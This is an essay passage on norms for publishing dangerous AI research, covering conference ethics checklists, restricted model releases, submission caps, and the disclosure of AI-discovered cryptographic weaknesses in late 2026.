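By 2024 the checklist suggested ways to limit harm, such as restricting access to a model or publishing a defence along with an attack, according to the wording reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). The checklist is still compulsory in the NeurIPS (2026) author handbook. The accompanying code of ethics goes further and tells authors who release models at high risk of misuse to include safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication if its authors break the code.

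This is a publication norm that covers content, timing and audience. Under the same code, authors should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. A written description sometimes suffices, so the two rules need not conflict, but authors have to work out the balance themselves.

Other conferences copied the idea. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) lists similar requirements at ICML and at leading conferences on computer vision, language processing and social media. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language processing conferences, acknowledges that the field's checklist is largely based on the NeurIPS one. Usually only reviewers saw the answers. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticized this practice at NeurIPS and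 argued that long checklists taught researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the answers would appear with accepted papers starting that year.

### Whether a warning changes the research

A norm can last for years and still have little effect. The best test so far comes from ICLR, a large conference that publishes every submission and review, including those of rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They then matched 446 rejected or withdrawn submissions by hand with versions that later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two.

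| Change after the ethics flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly wording | 153 |
| Methods and procedures | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 |
| Mainly methods | 5 |

Authors therefore left the methods and procedures in question unchanged in 83% of cases. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference might easily miss it.

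The figure probably makes ethics review look slightly worse than it is. A reviewer's flag can be mistaken, and the study could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. Authors have usually finished most of their experiments before reviewers see the paper, so changing the methods means redoing work. Changing how a finished model is released is often easier, and authors might do it more readily. Still, authors changed a procedure, including release, for only 71 of the 446 papers.

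Nishi and colleagues proposed that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review risky projects before the work is finished. The first proposal would take very little effort. But a conference controls only its own programme, and an author who disagrees with the reviewers can post the paper online the same day.

### The six recommendations

In May 2021, the Partnership on AI made six recommendations for responsible publication, aimed at individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. AI research now has some version of most of them.

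| Recommendation | What existed by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report a paper's contribution, likely consequences and computing use | Checklists cover consequences, and in language research computing costs too |
| Make discussion of consequences normal | No good measure |
| Review consequences early in a project | Some companies do, but Nishi and colleagues were still proposing it for conferences |
| Commend researchers who identify risks | NeurIPS told its reviewers to reward frankness in 2021 |
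| Have peer reviewers assess how authors dealt with consequences | NeurIPS reviewers take the checklist into account |
| Review risky papers separately | NeurIPS and ICLR have ethics reviews for flagged papers |

It is hard to identify a practice that began because of Partnership on AI's white paper. NeurIPS had introduced ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist six weeks before the recommendations came out. Partnership on AI cited the checklist as a positive step.

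The organisation seems to have had more influence while it was still working on the subject. It ran a workshop on broader impacts at NeurIPS in 2020, and the chairs who designed the checklist said they drew on views they heard there. Solaiman and colleagues report that in 2019 the software company Salesforce tried a process based on the project when it decided to publish a language model called CTRL. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a Partnership on AI committee to help design a contest for detecting fake video. People who write recommendations for a field may influence it more through their meetings than through the document they produce.

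Proposals that needed only a conference's consent did best. A programme committee can add a question to a form within months. Early review inside companies needs managers' agreement, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether managers have given it.

### When companies decide

By 2026 the decisions that worried people most were about releasing models, and conferences had no say in those. A company can release a model through its own website without submitting anything to NeurIPS. The checklist was still in use, but it regulated papers, and much of the danger by then came from products and downloadable weights.

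Companies review their own research, but Partnership on AI observed in 2021 that they rarely published the details, which made it hard to know how far they considered harm to society. Google was one of the few that had even outlined its process. Accounts of stricter vetting at Google DeepMind in 2025 raised the same difficulty because they came from current and former staff. Outsiders can't tell whether the company delayed a paper to prevent misuse or used that as a pretext to protect an idea.

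The restricted releases of 2026 look more like OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to approved users, much as OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with four partners in 2019, but on a larger scale. Altman credits the GPT-2 episode with teaching OpenAI to release systems gradually, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the 2019 release led to the later ones. Firms were already selling access to image recognition from their own servers in 2018, an arrangement that lets a company keep its weights secret and still earn money.

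The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and according to Raschka the model led one index of open-weight models a month later.

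Moonshot's approach appeals to people who value openness because everyone still gets the model. The protection was modest, since a model that scores 81% is still a capable hacker and anyone with the weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in. But the company accepted a worse result on a test that its rivals also care about, and no conference or government seems to have forced it to.

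### What secrecy would have produced anyway

Cost and competition can explain most of the decline in openness without any publication norm. Training a leading model is expensive, and a company that publishes its code helps its competitors. Developers would probably have kept the training code for most of 2025's notable models private even if nobody had worried about GPT-2.

The decisions made in the early trials are hard to explain as ordinary commercial secrecy, though good publicity may have been part of the reward. OpenAI explained its reasons for withholding GPT-2, let outsiders study the model, released a detector and eventually published every version. A company that only wanted to protect a product would have had little reason to publish every version. Leahy had no product to protect and gave up the credit for publishing first, and Moonshot gave up some performance.

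Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a mixed case. The company gave up the income from a general release for a time, and defenders used the model to find thousands of software flaws. It also kept the weights private, but it would have done that anyway. There is no comparable public evidence on Google DeepMind's stricter vetting, because outsiders cannot see which papers the company held back or why.

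The trials seem to have added practices for sharing a restricted model or result: partner access, legal templates, vetting and a stated reason for the restriction. They did not give anyone the authority to question a company's decision. Solaiman and colleagues had asked for frameworks, shared infrastructure and communication between labs, all of which depend on companies choosing to cooperate.

The trials therefore took little effort to set up, and parts of them lasted, but their benefits are harder to find. The rules' fit, in the sense used in the earlier worked example, was low because they mostly covered papers. The ethics reviewers and the habit of vetting recipients have lasted better than the compulsory paragraph, much as biosafety committees outlived the first DNA rules.

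### Rules made after the need was plain

Two institutions' recent responses to a flood of AI-assisted papers show how fast a field can act when it waits for a problem to become obvious.

Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026. The server's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and announced a limit of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October, which it called a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gave the total for October as 42,152, a record at the time and about 4% more than in September. The total might have risen further without the limit, but the limit can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers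 each.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which should discourage people from submitting work they can't defend. The two previous meetings had drawn about 800 submissions. In November 2026 the public list for the 2027 meeting had 1,665.

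This gives people who favour waiting some encouragement. Neither institution needed a plan from 2019, and anyone writing rules then would probably not have foreseen the problem. If the new rules work badly, the organisers can change them next year.

Conditions were unusually favourable, though. Each institution could see the problem in its own submissions and could impose a rule without anyone else's agreement. Delay did little harm, because weak papers mainly waste reviewers' time. The rules also address only how much people submit and whether they understand it, so they would allow someone to post a single paper containing a working attack on hospital software, as long as that person understood it.

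## The cryptographic weaknesses AI found in 2026

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about flaws their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages private. A wrong decision could have done far more harm than a flood of papers with little substance. This case is the most direct test so far of how people handle a dangerous AI result without a norm written for it.

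Many people confused two separate matters in the news. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers would solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but nobody has built one large enough to threaten encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on today, and they have kept the details secret.

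| Date in 2026 | Lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Before December, exact dates withheld | | Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses separately and tell the US government |
| 16 November | Anthropic shares its results with several cryptographers | |
| By 29 November | A review group of 21 cryptographers becomes public | |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the papers, and the group its assessment | |
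| 2 December | | US agencies and eight technology companies urge faster upgrades |
| 5 December | | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |

### An early sign

Claude Mythos Preview had already found mistakes in how several major software libraries implemented sound cryptographic methods, which patches can fix. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model could also find flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic methods. It had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method, and found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

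Anyone who took this as a sign of danger had about four months before US agencies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. The companies had found them some time earlier, so the real warning time was shorter and may have been zero.

### What the lattice papers showed

The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explained in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that a lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the crossings on graph paper but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Cryptographers expected some lattice problems to be too hard even for quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, chose structured lattices for several of its post-quantum standards. Their extra regularity makes encryption more efficient, but it may also give attackers more to exploit.

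Anthropic's main result was a quantum method that exploits this regularity. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the method's importance was theoretical. If engineers enlarged the standards in a certain way, the protection against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

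At the sizes people use, the new method needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. CIRG estimated that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but have less regularity to exploit.

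These estimates are the main reason publication looked safe. An attacker who read the papers would learn a method far worse than those already known, while the people who choose encryption systems would learn more about which designs to trust. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, only defenders could act on the knowledge.

That judgement may not last. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack soon, and nobody knows whether improvements will reduce the resources needed to break real systems. CIRG still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised organisations to use the highest security level they could support, combine methods that depend on different mathematics, and build systems in which one method can be replaced quickly.

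The quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson was gloomier about the theory in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written just before the papers came out. He thought that if the result was correct, some of the main kinds of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", and he expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. He agreed that nobody was in imminent danger. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a theoretical weakness that nobody can yet exploit. Johnson reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) that the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, had announced no plans to drop the affected standard it was adopting.

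CIRG also asked AI labs to report which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Norms for dangerous research usually concern successful attacks, but a serious attack that fails is evidence that a system is sound. A lab can usually publish a failed attack without helping anyone do harm.

### A review group in two weeks

*Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had announced the review group CIRG on social media. Weis then said that the group was independent of the company and that nobody should read his post as a hint. CIRG lists 21 members from universities, research institutes and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. They advise on disclosing a break in encryption, communicating with the people affected and planning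 for resilience.

The group did not explain on its site how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026), a single-source news summary, reported that the group had discussed Anthropic's results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT in November.

The cryptographers had 14 days between receiving the results and publishing their assessment. They moved much faster than Microsoft's protein team or the American physicists who censored fission papers. But Microsoft had to develop and distribute a repair, while CIRG only had to work out how serious an attack was. CIRG could not require Anthropic to delay publication or to show its results to anyone else.

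The group's independence is hard to judge from one case, which came from the company whose employee announced the group. Its assessment wasn't especially favorable to anyone, though. The group warned that the attack would probably improve and urged standards bodies to prepare more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

### How a paper's title got out

Partnership on AI had suggested that researchers could withhold work without losing credit for it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a longer text. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash completely, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the hash. A lab could therefore post the hash of a secret paper and later release the paper to prove that it existed when the hash was posted. Joliot's group might have worried less about credit in 1939 with such a tool.

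Charles Hoskinson, one of the many cryptographers briefed on the lattice result, posted a hash of the main paper's title. According to Aaronson, he wanted to be able to prove later that he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to recover the title, essentially by guessing plausible wordings until one produced the same hash. Anthropic was about to publish anyway, so the leak probably did little harm.

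The weakness was in the text Hoskinson hashed, which was a title and therefore easy to guess. Suppose somebody knows the subject of a paper and can think of ten possible choices for each of ten parts of its title. That gives ten billion titles, which a computer checking a million a second would get through in under three hours. Adding forty secret random digits to the title before hashing it would multiply the number of guesses by 10<sup>40</sup>, making guessing impractical. So Partnership on AI's idea can still work, but only for people who know about this precaution.

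Even a secure hash shows the public that a lab has something and had it by a certain date. Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to reveal exactly when they made their unpublished discoveries. For results that sensitive, the private repository Wasil and colleagues recommended would be safer, since it could record the date without making it public.

### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" (text in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other US offices said in a joint statement that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

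The two messages could both be true, though they sounded contradictory. The NSA also warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted material to read once they had the means. A weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years may not matter much to someone shopping online today, but it matters a great deal to an intelligence service whose messages must stay secret for thirty. Upgrading can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied, though keeping the method secret can delay when someone reads them.

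Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the discovery independently of the companies. Its technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

In their joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods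 or "exact discovery timelines".

As Johnson noted on 6 December, neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards. They also had not said whether the discoveries broke those standards or only weakened some of the assumptions behind them. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

Replacing an encryption method takes much longer than patching a program, because banks, browsers, phones and government offices all have to switch and still be able to communicate with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Organisations with old equipment will presumably take longer. Other labs may well find the weaknesses before most of the world has upgraded, so secrecy might protect the early part of the upgrade but can't be relied on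 to last until the end.

### What people had prepared

Here are the answers that the companies and the government gave, in effect, to Whittlestone and Ovadya's five questions.

| Question | Lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What release options exist? | Private briefing, then full publication | Public warning without methods or names |
| When does each apply? | No public criteria | No public criteria |
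| By what process? | Two weeks with outside cryptographers | Private report to the US government, then consultation |
| Who decides? | Anthropic | Unclear, though the companies consulted the government |
| Who runs it, and who pays? | CIRG's members, in a personal capacity | The companies and several agencies |

Both companies already practiced coordinated disclosure in software security, but that practice didn't settle whom to warn, because nobody owns a piece of mathematics. They chose to warn the US government, which could at least advise the owners of its most sensitive systems.

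The most valuable preparation was the replacement cryptography, because otherwise officials would have had to warn people about a weakness with no alternative to offer. NIST had already produced post-quantum standards, and President Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed up adoption of the standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA issued its December advisory shortly before an existing deadline of 1 January for national security systems.

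Cryptographers did this work because they feared quantum computers. By luck, it also protects against the flaws AI found in older systems, because the new standards depend on different mathematics. The protection is imperfect, since organisations are now hurrying towards standards whose long-term security the lattice papers have made less certain. Ben-Sasson and CIRG both advise against depending on any single method. Ben-Sasson has spent years on a rival approach and runs a company in the field, but the advice is sound whichever approach does best.

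### What people improvised

Nobody seems to have had a plan for rumours. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* described vague social media posts by employees, claims by researchers that they had seen the findings, and alarmed chatter among cryptographers. Over the last weekend of November, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase felt it necessary to announce that it knew of no specific practical threat.

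Aaronson had written that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of the new algorithms would break cryptography in use. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that much of the early alarm looked like a misreading of those remarks. People online called Aaronson a rumour-monger, and one demanded that his university fire him. Aaronson replied that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him direct questions. He also couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't released the lattice paper as soon as rumours began, given that it endangered nobody.

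That complaint is hard to answer, though wanting two weeks of outside review seems reasonable. A short statement agreed before the briefings might have served both purposes, and it would have given everyone briefed something true to say. Anthropic could have confirmed that it had a theoretical result, that the result threatened nothing in use, and that the papers would appear on 30 November.

The order of events made the confusion worse. On Monday, independent cryptographers reassured people that the lattice result did not affect today's encryption. On Wednesday, the NSA revealed that other discoveries did affect some of it. Both messages were accurate, but a reader who didn't know there were two sets of findings would naturally think somebody had been wrong or dishonest. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a "chaotic rollout" that left even security experts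 struggling to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

Experts spent much of the week calming people down. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that they agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. By Saturday, a US official was assuring reporters that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't need to hoard food.

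### Objections to the secrecy

The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, made the fullest case against how the government and the companies handled the unpublished findings. NIST sets the standards that civilian organisations follow, but it issued only one short statement, which named no algorithms and appeared to concern only the lattice papers. The most useful official source was the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As he understood it, the experts who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke.

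Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and be more likely to take important systems offline. He compared such an upgrade to the work on computer clocks before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. He had no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

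A serious objection to telling one government first is that an agency reading foreign communications has a reason to want other people's encryption to stay weak for a while, even if it behaves well. In this case the NSA briefed its British counterpart and issued a public warning, which a purely self-interested agency might not have done, but that was its own choice. A norm could require labs to notify standards bodies or allied governments at the same time, so that no single agency could keep the warning to itself.

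There is a good case for withholding the attack methods. Publishing them would help attackers immediately but would hardly help defenders, who need to know what to replace but not how the attack works. The case for withholding the names of the affected systems is weaker. Naming them would show attackers where to point their own AI models, but the NSA's guidance had to specify which cryptographic methods to remove, and an engineer was soon using it to work out what the companies had found. As the guidance gets more specific, attackers learn more from it, while the public still has to guess.

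### Goldwasser's distinction

After the news, some people argued that American AI companies shouldn't do cryptographic research at all. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who received the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she distinguished being cautious about disclosing a discovery from slowing down discovery.

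She considered responsible disclosure essential, especially when people need time to understand a result and prepare a defence. But she argued that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades publicly trying to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories, so stopping legitimate research would leave the flaws for an adversary to find. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

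American policy on dangerous biology does nearly the opposite, restricting experiments far more than publication. The difference makes sense because an experiment on a virus can create a new danger, whereas the flaws in an encryption method exist whether or not anyone looks for them. People can also replace an encryption method, though slowly, but they can't replace the bodies that viruses infect.

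Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an obvious interest in being allowed to continue. Her argument also doesn't fully support what the companies did, because open scrutiny requires outsiders to see the results, and here they can see only a warning. The search also carries some risk, because someone who stole the model or its notes might get the attack without discovering it themselves.

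The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards could hinder academic cryptographers, whose job is to develop such attacks. A system for vetting researchers, like the one Microsoft set up for its protein data, would let them continue. Otherwise, much of the scrutiny that Goldwasser values could end up being done inside two or three companies.

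### The case that improvisation worked

Someone who favours waiting to write norms could find support in these weeks. A capable review group assembled and finished its work before the lattice papers came out. Two competitors told the government about their findings and issued a joint statement, though each might have preferred to take the credit alone. Allied agencies shared information. As of 6 December, the secret methods had not become public. The confusion lasted about a week before the companies and the government coordinated their messages. A committee that had spent five years writing rules for dangerous AI research might not have thought of lattices, and might have produced a slower process.

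Much of this depended on favourable circumstances. By the companies' account, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, so a week of confusion caused little lasting harm. Both companies were American, already worked with the same government and were willing to keep quiet. Lattice experts already knew what questions to ask. Most importantly, replacement standards already existed. They had taken years of open work, so they are hard to count as a success for improvisation.

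It is also too early to say that the secrecy worked. The companies say they reported promptly to the government, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates, which the companies are withholding. An attacker who had found the same weaknesses would have strong reason to hide the discovery. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, and by mid-2027 it should be clearer whether organisations much slower than Anthropic and OpenAI can meet it.
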